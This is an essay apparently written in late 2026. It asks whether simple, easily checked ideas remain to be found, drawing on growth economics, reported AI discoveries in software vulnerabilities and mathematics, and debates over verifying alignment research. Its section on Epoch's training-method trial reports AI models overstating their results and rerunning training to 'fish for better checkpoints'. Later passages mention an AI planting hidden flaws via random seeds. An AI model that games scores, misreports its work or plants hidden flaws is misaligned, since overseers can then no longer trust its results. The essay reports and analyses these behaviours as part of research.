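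The burden of knowledge can make ideas much harder to find on average while hardly affecting the simplest ones. As specialities narrow, fewer people know enough about two of them to combine them, which was part of the reason the maser was delayed. But an idea that requires little knowledge, such as jerking a shuttle across a loom with a string, shouldn't become much harder to find because the rest of the subject has grown.

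### Weaker researchers on average

Research may also seem less productive because the mix of people doing it has changed. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) report that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best at research were already doing it, this expansion would have lowered the average researcher's ability.

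Ekerdt and Wu can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from earnings. Researchers who moved to other jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession are less able than the typical researcher. In their model, the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to university.

According to the summary of a newer version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, the fall in research productivity, adjusted for researchers' ability, is half what earlier work found. Bloom and colleagues' measure for the whole economy fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, so the adjustment would leave a 4-fold fall. Weaker researchers would account for the other factor of two.

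Bloom and colleagues had tried to allow for talent by dividing spending by pay, since weaker researchers should earn less. They admit that this may not fully work, because the graduates whose pay they used may have become less able on average as more people went to university. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate has a different weakness, because a researcher's salary may have little to do with the value of their ideas. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, this part of the decline will stop when the share of people in research stops rising. Taking that into account makes their forecast of long-run growth 1.85 times as high.

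### More combinations than anyone can test

Martin Weitzman's "Recombinant Growth" (1998) is the best-known argument that ideas won't run out. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, as oral rehydration combined salt with sugar, and combinations multiply faster than the ideas they are made from. Doubling the number of ideas from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of possible pairs from 499,500 to 1,999,000. Weitzman concluded that growth would eventually depend on how many combinations people could afford to develop, because the possible combinations would be practically unlimited.

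Suppose researchers know 1,000 ideas and can test 10,000 pairs of them a year. Testing every pair would take 50 years. If the number of ideas and the testing capacity both doubled, it would take 100 years, and if both doubled again, 200. The backlog of untested pairs keeps growing even though testing capacity grows as fast as the number of ideas. The untested pairs of chemicals that Foster and colleagues counted in biomedicine are a backlog of this kind.

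New ideas can come from combining old ones and still cost more to find. Most pairs are worthless, and if the useful share shrinks as the list grows, each useful idea will take more tests. Kortum's model and Weitzman's differ more over which ideas remain to be found. In Weitzman's, every discovery creates new candidates, some of which could be simple and easy to check, so a field can never permanently run out of such ideas. There is some evidence of this in medicine, where a 2025 study by Teng found that drug companies are discovering fewer new molecular groups, but that drugs combining known groups have made up for it.

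### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything that makes ideas produce less growth will look like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched patents to all American firms from 1977 onwards, then measured separately how many patents the firms got from their research and how much the firms grew as a result of those patents.

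Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about 50% over the period. A firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and about 4.6% more at the end. The link between patents and growth also strengthened. Around 1980, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. By 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But firms' average growth from other causes declined.

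This seems to contradict the earlier finding that patents per researcher were falling, which Kortum had set out to explain. But most of Kortum's evidence predates the late 1970s, and many later studies used only companies listed on the stock market. Fort and colleagues also found that patents per dollar fell among listed companies, whose share of American patents dropped from 63% to 55%.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and if the patent office approved applications more readily, patents per dollar would rise even if the number of ideas didn't. So Fort and colleagues also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both rose relative to research spending, although breakthroughs per dollar surged in the middle of the period, then fell. However, the study covers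 only four decades of American firms, and it doesn't explain the results for crops, where Bloom and colleagues measured yields directly. It mainly casts doubt on using slow economic growth as evidence that ideas are scarce.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may just have become harder to sell. The difference matters to anyone hoping to speed up progress by adding many new researchers, including AI systems. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the economy needs more and better researchers if Bloom and colleagues are right, but if Fort and colleagues are right, many of the extra ideas would be held up at a later stage. Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works at the Economic Innovation Group, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

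### Whether science became less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become much less disruptive. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a measure related to the one Chu and Evans used. Scores range from −1, if later works that cite a paper or patent always cite its references too, to 1, if they never do. The average score in the social sciences fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, and other fields had similar falls.

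Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute the decline to gaps in the data. Many entries in the databases have no reference list, usually because the database failed to record it. Later papers can't be counted as citing references that aren't listed, so any paper with a missing list automatically scores 1 once it is cited. Suppose all other papers score 0 on average, and the share with missing lists drops from 40% to 4%. The average score then falls from 0.40 to 0.04, even though scientists are doing the same kind of work. Holst and colleagues also found that a plotting mistake had left these papers out of the charts of scores.

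Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains when they exclude such papers. The size of the decline is therefore in doubt, and its existence probably is too, until the two groups agree on how to handle the missing data. Chu and Evans's comparison of large and small fields could have the same problem if small fields have more gaps in their records.

Even a perfect measure of disruption would be a poor guide to how many easily checked ideas there are. A simple trick that improves an existing method often scores low, because people who use it also cite the older method.

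### From average cost to the cheap ideas that remain

The average effort needed to find a new idea can rise a great deal even if there are as many easy ones to find as before. Suppose that a field finds ten easy ideas a year, which take one researcher-year each, and ten harder ones, which take 19 each. The average is ten researcher-years. Thirty years later, the field still finds ten ideas a year that take one researcher-year each, but the ten harder ones now take 199 each, so the average has risen tenfold, to 100.

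Research on chips and crops is especially likely to give this impression because its goal stays the same. An engineer whose job is to fit more transistors on a chip can't switch to an easier problem when the simple methods run out. Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy includes new kinds of product, but they acknowledge that finding new kinds could be as easy as ever if all the researchers added since the 1930s had worked on improving existing products. They think this is unlikely because no growth model they know of would produce that result.

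An easily checked idea that turns up late is equally weak evidence that many more remain. The number found each year is roughly the number remaining, multiplied by the number of researchers and by the chance that any one researcher finds a given idea that year. If 1,000 researchers find one such idea every ten years, there may be 10 left, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, or 1,000 left, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million. A field with 1,000 left would have many easily checked ideas, but none that its current researchers could easily find.

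Multiple discoveries could help distinguish these cases. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish appear in the next. Suppose two teams search a field independently and each finds 20 easily checked ideas. If both found 10 of the same ideas, each team has found about half of what is there, so the total is about 40, of which 10 remain undiscovered. If they have only one in common, the total is about 400, and 361 remain.

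The method's estimate is too low when the two teams think alike, as clustered researchers tend to, because they find the same ideas even if many others exist. It also misses ideas that neither team had a real chance of finding. Two teams with very different training would therefore give a better estimate than two from the same department.

Knowing when each idea's prerequisites became available would also help show whether easily checked ideas are running out. If nearly all those found in the past few years depend on recent tools, earlier researchers have probably found most of what the older tools allowed. If many would have worked fifty years ago, there are still ideas to find with the older tools. Potter's dates are a step towards this for well-known older inventions. Researchers would also need to record the ideas they tested without success, since the effort of finding an idea includes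 the failures before it. The economic studies have no such records for easily checked ideas, so they can't show whether the supply is running out.

### Young fields

Research productivity doesn't always fall from the start. For cancer, it rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it declined, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas may get easier to find at first. Fort and colleagues attribute the surge in breakthrough patents to personal computers and the internet, which produced a burst of new ideas that levelled off as the field matured. *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them, and that over much longer periods growth has usually accelerated.

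The models imply that a young field should have more ideas that take little work to find, because newcomers have less to learn before they reach the frontier and the best existing result is easier to beat.

In Kortum's model, the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how much work a field has already done, so it rises sooner in a field that grows quickly. If a field with 100 researcher-years of work behind it expands to 1,000 people, it will do as much work in the next five weeks as in its whole history. The period when ideas are easy to find could end within a few years, unless the newcomers repeat one another's work or all search in the same few places.

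A new field can also rely on older methods. Alignment research is only a couple of decades old, but it borrows many of its methods from machine learning, where people have been trying simple ideas for much longer. Its untried simple ideas are more likely to lie in questions that machine learning researchers had little reason to ask before, such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors.

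## What AI systems found when they joined the search

In 2026 AI systems began searching many of the fields that people had searched for decades. Their training is very different from people's, so their results are a rough test of how many easily checked ideas people had missed. If people had missed only a few, discovery should hardly have sped up.

In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined whether the pace of discovery had changed. *How much has discovery accelerated?* plots public records of discovery and treats January 2026 as the point when AI's effect might begin to show. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities rose sharply and mathematical results rose somewhat, but improvements to algorithms showed no clear change. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that it probably still contains mistakes.

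### Software flaws and training records

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something they shouldn't. A suspected vulnerability is often easy to check, because anyone can try the attack on their own copy of the program.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Of those, credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data over the internet | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
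| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

In cURL and OpenSSL, AI accounts for most of the increase. In the other two, finds credited to AI make up a small part of it, though people may not always mention the tools they used. Many of the finds were minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. Across all software, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%.

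Later figures make the increase harder to dismiss as trivial. *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They're just not evenly distributed* (Saxe, 2026) counts only flaws that let an attacker break into a business system over the internet without a login or anyone clicking on anything. There were about 126 of these a quarter in 2025 and 617 from July to September 2026.

The clearest record of progress in algorithms comes from nanoGPT, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps by the spring of 2026. People made the biggest improvements. Muon, a new rule for updating the model's weights, cut the time by 21% in October 2024, and developers have since used it to train some very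 large models. Another contestant saved 8% by borrowing a pattern of connections from a 2015 image-processing network.

METR counts five contributions from AI. Two saved about 1% each, one by replacing slow loops with a faster library and the other by merging two operations. In a similar competition for image recognition, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is good but not outstanding by that competition's standards.

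Language models have had even less visible effect on the chess engine Stockfish. On the same hardware, it has gained about 50 Elo rating points a year since 2013, enough for a newer version to score about 57% against the one from a year earlier. By August 2026, contributors had credited a language model in only one change to the program, which made the code 0.6% faster.

### Mathematics after August

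By METR's August count, AI had helped solve only three problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, from five well-known lists. That count was out of date by 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems to try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and claims to have solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

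The model made progress on about 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. Most announcements of AI results don't include a hit rate. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. Even $11,000 would pay a mathematician for only a month or two.

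A smaller trial had a lower success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* gave five AI models the same 68 open problems and $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none. Bloom had picked the 68 for their interest and difficulty, and they were still unsolved after a year of people trying AI on his list. The trial also required every proof to be in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

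On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. In early December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

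In an older estimate, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that about half of the conjectures it took from Wikipedia were resolved within a hundred years. At that rate, about one open problem in 300 would be resolved in any six months, so 32 in 100 is around ninety times as many. The two lists aren't strictly comparable, and people remember conjectures partly because they stayed open so long, but no plausible correction would remove a difference of that size.

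### Short finds and long proofs

Only some of these results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, are ideas that a person could have checked in minutes. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* recounts that in late July people also announced that two other conjectures were false, one 30 years old and the other 153. Such results suggested that AI was mainly good at finding a single object that nobody had thought to try.

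The later data don't support that view. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These shares are only a rough guide to how many of the new results are simple, because a counterexample can be long and a general proof can be short.

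Some of the results are not simple. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Under the full hypothesis, all the relevant zeros of a certain function lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. The paper rules out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side, whereas earlier mathematicians could exclude only a sliver that narrows along the strip. The proof of the full hypothesis came six weeks later, in 17 million lines of Lean. A 76,000-line version existed by 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

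These proofs still take people little effort to check, because a computer does nearly all the checking. A person only has to confirm that the Lean statement says what it should, and for the 199-page paper that statement is nine lines long. A mathematician in 1950 would have needed months or years to check either proof, if it was possible at all, so the ease of checking them today doesn't mean that a simple idea had gone undiscovered since 1859.

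A few long proofs contain a short idea that specialists could have borrowed from other work themselves. Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a manifold, a kind of smooth space, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. In a comment in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The trick was already in print, as were the medical articles that Swanson combined, but hardly anyone knew it as well as Sauer did and also worked on both problems.

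The mathematical results also come from questions that somebody had already written down. People who compile problem lists tend to choose questions with answers that experts will recognise, and some accept no others. Every problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems comes with a program that can check any proposed solution. One asks for a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody has found one, but a computer could check a proposed table in seconds. Laennec had no such list, and someone had to wonder what chest sounds might reveal before anyone could confirm the value of the stethoscope.

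A proof also doesn't show that a result is useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some uses to follow once people understand the new ideas, which may take much longer than checking the proofs.

### Apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty offer a simple model of what happens when AI agents join a search. Like Price's blindfolded pickers, they are picking apples, but here the apples hang at different heights. People can reach the whole tree, while agents can reach only those below a height λ, a fraction of the tree. Agents are much cheaper for the apples they can reach. If people find apples at rate r_H and agents at rate r_A, and x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on each, the share of apples left is

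λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H).

The first term is the apples within the agents' reach and the second is those above it. Only human effort shrinks the second term.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples (λ = 0.6) and work five times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 5, r_H = 1). The table shows what happens if a field spends only on agents. The last two columns give the rate at which agents or people would pick apples if the field spent a little more on them, as a share of the original crop.

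| Spent on agents | Apples left | Return on more agent effort | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 1.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.36 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.72 | 42% | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Agents start out three times as productive as people, because they work five times as fast on 60% of the tree. They lose this advantage as they clear the lower branches. The returns to agents and people are equal when e^(−5x_A) = 1/6, or x_A = (ln 6)/5 ≈ 0.36. The field should then switch to people, because half the apples are left and agents can't reach four fifths of them. Spending the same amount on agents again would pick only another 8% of the original crop. Cunningham and Shetty therefore say that even if one agent is worth a week of a researcher's time, two agents may not be worth two weeks.

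Now suppose that a new AI model can reach 80% of the tree. The agents can now reach apples that nobody has touched, so they are worth using again. After another 0.36 units of spending, a quarter of the apples are left, and the field should switch back to people. Each better AI model produces a one-off jump in progress, whereas many other models of AI research predict a permanent speedup.

The model leaves out people who use AI to help them search. It also assumes that picking one apple never brings another within reach.

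### Whether progress came in jumps

The best small-scale evidence for the model comes from an experiment Karpathy ran in March 2026, when he had an AI agent try to improve his code for training a small language model. Each test took about five minutes. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had tuned the code himself and missed all of them, so easily checked improvements had gone unfound. But the average gain was only about half a percent, and he didn't consider the changes groundbreaking research.

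In mathematics, the results of 2026 came in bursts with new models. Claude Fable 5 found the Jacobian counterexample in July, OpenAI's Astra produced ten results in August, an unreleased OpenAI model produced the October manuscripts, and internal Claude models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Before most of these results, Tao had said that AI had helped with about fifty Erdős problems and that some six hundred were left. He guessed that a few more would be solved with the next big advance in the models.

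Other parts of the model fit less well. The agents' reach rose so quickly that there was never a long period when only people could make progress. Cunningham and Shetty anticipated this to some extent, since they expected frequent releases to make the overall trend look smooth. But the trend would also be smooth if AI simply sped up research, so one can't distinguish the two accounts from the trend alone.

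The results also build on one another. When one discovery makes another easier, a search can keep producing results after the easiest initial discoveries have been made. OpenAI's 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, and four other papers in the release cite the 199-page paper.

The limit on an agent's reach also seems less sharp than λ suggests. OpenAI says the 199-page proof didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used much more than three hours of computing. If more computing lets a model reach a greater height, running the same model for longer would help more than the table suggests. A direct test would be to rerun one model on the problems it has already failed, with ten times as much computing, and publish how many more it solves.

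The number of new vulnerabilities is another possible test, because it should fall once agents have found most of the flaws within their reach. It was still rising in October, and at that month's pace Saxe expects about 740 serious vulnerabilities in the last quarter of the year. Either there were very many flaws to find, or new models keep bringing more of them within reach.

### Inventing a training method

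Karpathy's agent improved a program that already worked. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could come up with a new idea (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch chose a recent method from a human-written paper that describes how a language model can learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper and had no internet access, each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors to find an equally good method.

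Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When compared over equal running times, it achieved 15%. The method also seems to be copied from older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch's researchers had to go through the transcripts to find out whether a higher score reflected a real improvement, so the results were no longer easy to check.

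Two newer models were probably trained on the paper but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments went badly. This resembles the early history of the stomach bacterium, when a correct idea failed its first tests because someone got a detail wrong.

This trial doesn't show that AI is far worse than people at inventing methods. It covers only one discovery, which Epoch picked after it had already succeeded. Most human projects don't succeed either, and a researcher told to invent something equally good in the same time would probably have failed too.

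### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models and human experts on the same eight research problems, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The best AI model did better than the human experts. Participants could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one graphics processor.

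Each model was scored by how much computing it needed to match the best of at least two experts on each task. A model has a multiplier of 2 if it reaches in 20 hours the score that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An AI attempt cost about $280, and an expert's attempt cost about $9,100, including pay.

The models have improved faster at getting to a good result than at getting a better one. Their multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months. But newer models keep finding improvements for longer. 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

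Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by sorting 540 of the models' final submissions into tuned versions of known recipes, combinations of known parts, modifications of a known part, and inventions, which have at least one part that appears nowhere in the literature. None of the submissions was an invention, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either; 20% were tuned versions, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. A week of work on a well-defined task rarely calls for an invention, so TasteVal can't show whether the models or the experts are better at having new ideas.

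The models' advantage also depends on quick feedback. Scoring a submission usually took under ten minutes. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not done the harder version. If the drop is real, it matters for automated alignment researchers, since much of alignment has no agreed score.

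In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models matched researchers' broad directions but were much worse at matching their concrete approaches. A low score could be a good sign for finding neglected ideas, though, because a proposal that human researchers would not have published for thirty years would count as a failure.

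### Why some fields sped up more than others

Easy checking seems to be necessary for a burst of discoveries, but it isn't enough. Programs, proofs and counterexamples are all easy to test, and discovery sped up in all three fields. But METR saw no clear acceleration in the nanoGPT competition, where a run takes under two minutes. Slow feedback better explains the difficulty with large language models. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to struggle with the main stage of training, because it takes a long and expensive run to learn whether a change works at full scale.

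METR's researchers suggest that spending may matter. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in computing credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and fear of attacks led others to look harder too. No similar sum has gone into chess engines. But AI systems didn't need that much money to find new results in mathematics. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the tokens needed to find OpenAI's ten August results would have cost about $2,000 in total. And the AI researcher Jerry Tworek says people have already used a great many tokens on nanoGPT and achieved little.

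Secrecy could hide much of the progress in AI. Companies have reason to keep better training methods secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with building frontier language models. The gains that companies announce are modest. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves code, made one important operation 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini model by 1%. But secrecy can't explain the lack of change in Stockfish, because its code is public and its developers have nothing to gain from hiding improvements.

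Part of the difference may come from how METR measured each field. It counted vulnerabilities, so a minor flaw added as much to the total as a serious one, but for Stockfish and nanoGPT it measured the size of the improvement. A hundred tiny finds would therefore greatly raise the first measure and barely change the second. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in two days, a count that suggests a much more dramatic acceleration than their combined size does.

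The fields also differ in how many targets they offer. OpenAI could try 4,000 open problems and publish the 9% on which its model made progress. Someone looking for vulnerabilities can move on to another program once the easy ones in the first have been found. But everyone who works on Stockfish is trying to improve the same engine, and a new idea counts only if it beats everything the others have already added. Similarly, in Kortum's model each record makes the next one harder to set. An agent that is good at easy finds will help a field with thousands of half-explored targets far more than one where everybody has been working on the same program for years.

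This last explanation fits the evidence best, though METR's optimisation records stop in August 2026. The models that produced most of the year's mathematics came later, and nobody has yet reported whether they did better at chess engines.

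## Whether a good alignment idea can be recognised

In 2026, AI systems made the most discoveries in fields with proofs to verify, programs to attack or scores to beat. Alignment researchers have scores too, but they most want to know whether a system will do what its overseers intend when it is more capable than they are. Nobody can safely find that out by building such a system and watching what happens. An idea about alignment could therefore be simple and still be hard to check.

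### A textbook from the future

Yudkowsky makes the case for pessimism with a thought experiment. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) in six months. Without the book, they are like the people who trained neural networks with sigmoids before anyone had popularised the rectifier. Fields usually learn which simple ideas work by trying many that don't. In alignment, he argues, the first attempt with a system able to kill everyone has to succeed, because nobody will get another try. Careful developers also have limited time, because he expects others to catch up with the leader within about two years.

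He thinks people would solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. He would also accept a very powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, which is a lower standard of success than critics sometimes suppose.

Nobody can read the textbook, so the evidence that its ideas are simple has to come from other fields, and that evidence is mixed. Three short formulas refuted the Jacobian conjecture, but one of OpenAI's October proofs took 199 pages. The closest thing to a trial of such a textbook is Karpathy's experiment, which applied later ideas to the 1989 digit-reading network. They helped a great deal, but much further improvement would have required a bigger computer. Some chapters of an alignment textbook might be just as hard to use today.

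History better supports the claim that simple ideas can take decades to find, even if the rectifier is a weak example. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* warns that researchers may not see a solution when it becomes important, or within the next two years. About a third of the inventions on Potter's list came more than fifty years after their earliest plausible date. But how long an idea takes to find also depends on who is looking, as the mathematical results of 2026 showed.

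Optimists object most to the claim that alignment allows no failed attempts. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of disaster at about 5%, wrote a reply to an interview in which Yudkowsky called it nearly certain. Pope argues that new ways of making AI more capable usually work with existing alignment methods, so researchers can learn something about future systems from failures with current ones. He also rejects Yudkowsky's comparison of alignment to computer security. In security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because the attackers adapt. A training process has no such attacker, so Pope considers a method that gives AI systems good values 99% of the time very close to a full solution.

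Pope is right that training doesn't adapt in this way, but a 1% failure rate is acceptable only if people survive the failures. If developers used the method on 69 systems, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 50%. Pope accepts that a system with bad enough values would itself be an adversary. One reader of his reply added that a system may meet opportunities in the world that never came up in training.

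Pope also points out that Yudkowsky misjudged how hard it was to get generative adversarial networks working. These networks learn to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Yudkowsky assumed they were too unstable to have worked on the first try, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked within a day. Another reader had heard that many people tried similar ideas before Goodfellow and failed. Without a record of those attempts, nobody can settle how hard the idea was to get working.

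### Checking research and producing it

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which Jan Leike wrote while he worked at OpenAI, proposes building an automated alignment researcher and having people judge its work. This saves time only if research is easier to judge than to produce. Leike thinks it is, just as spectators can tell who is winning a game they play badly and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also told 80,000 Hours that many tasks people care about, including alignment research, are easier to judge than to do.

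Leike admits that there are exceptions. You can write your own signature in a second, but other people may struggle to tell whether it is yours. In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out to him that digital signatures are the opposite. They are very hard to produce without a secret key, but anyone can verify them.

Some of his best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and its reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. Even so, committees that judged the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. That is better than chance, but not by a huge margin, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree because they share a blind spot.

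Leike argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, even a human researcher who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that research by people may still be easier to judge, because colleagues often have good evidence that a researcher is honestly trying to do good work, and such evidence is harder to get for an AI system. Leike agrees that dishonesty would make checking harder. A malicious system could plant a flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code.

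The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He thinks AI systems learn a task best when five things are true:

- People agree on what a good answer is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result closely tracks the quality of the answer.
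- The check ranks answers instead of just passing or failing them.

The mathematical results of 2026 fit this law well. The nanoGPT competition fits it less well, since AI agents had contributed little by August despite the quick feedback. Wei notes that some ideas are easy to propose but slow to verify, such as a diet of only bison and broccoli. He also says that people can often make checking easier by preparing in advance, for example by writing tests for a program. Alignment benchmarks are this kind of preparation, and their usefulness depends on the quality of their tests.

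John Wentworth denies that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. He thinks people get this impression from problems in NP, which are by definition the ones whose answers are easy to check. As a counterexample, he notes that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

A reader replied that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program, since someone who wants a program that stops can ask for one that obviously does and reject anything else. The reader also argued that even a well-hidden flaw is easy to confirm once somebody points it out, citing a contest for writing deceptive code, where laypeople can quickly recognise the tricks once they know where to look. Someone else answered that juries are unreliable even though lawyers point out the mistakes in each other's arguments.

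In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth describes his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He says that if he studied almost any object in his house, he would find an avoidable fault he hadn't thought to check for. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects AI systems to produce alignment research with similar hidden faults, because the people who delegate the work don't know what to look for. One commenter said that studying popular products had instead mostly revealed clever features.

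If Wentworth is right, large improvements that nobody has noticed should be common. He predicts that AI algorithms will become at least a hundred times as efficient soon after AI systems get better than people at writing numerical algorithms. METR's August figures showed nothing like this, though companies may keep such improvements secret.

Leike's plan also needs checking to be much easier than finding. If checking 1,000 hours of work takes 12 hours, one reviewer can keep up with about 80 researchers, but if it takes 500 hours, the reviewer can keep up with only two.

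### Five kinds of alignment result

How much easier a result is to check than to find depends on the kind of result. Carlsmith divides research into work that people judge by whether a number improved, work they judge by experiment or mathematics, and work they can judge only by thinking about it. The table divides alignment results a little more finely.

| Kind of result | Is it easily checked? | What a false positive would cost |
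|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Yes, by running the test again | Little, unless developers release a model because of it |
| Formal proof | Yes, but only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions | Misplaced trust in a system the assumptions don't describe |
| Prediction about a model's internals | Partly, by changing the model and seeing what happens | Wasted research, or a monitor that misses what it was built to detect |
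| Conceptual argument | No, because experts can only debate it | Possibly years of work in the wrong direction |
| Claim about systems more capable than any yet tested | No, because tests on weaker systems are only indirect evidence | Possibly a catastrophe, with no second attempt |

An alignment benchmark might measure how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tasks. A better score is easy to confirm, but may not mean the model behaves better in real use. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which tested AI agents on ten problems of this kind, calls such measurements only proxies for how models behave after release. It also leaves open whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

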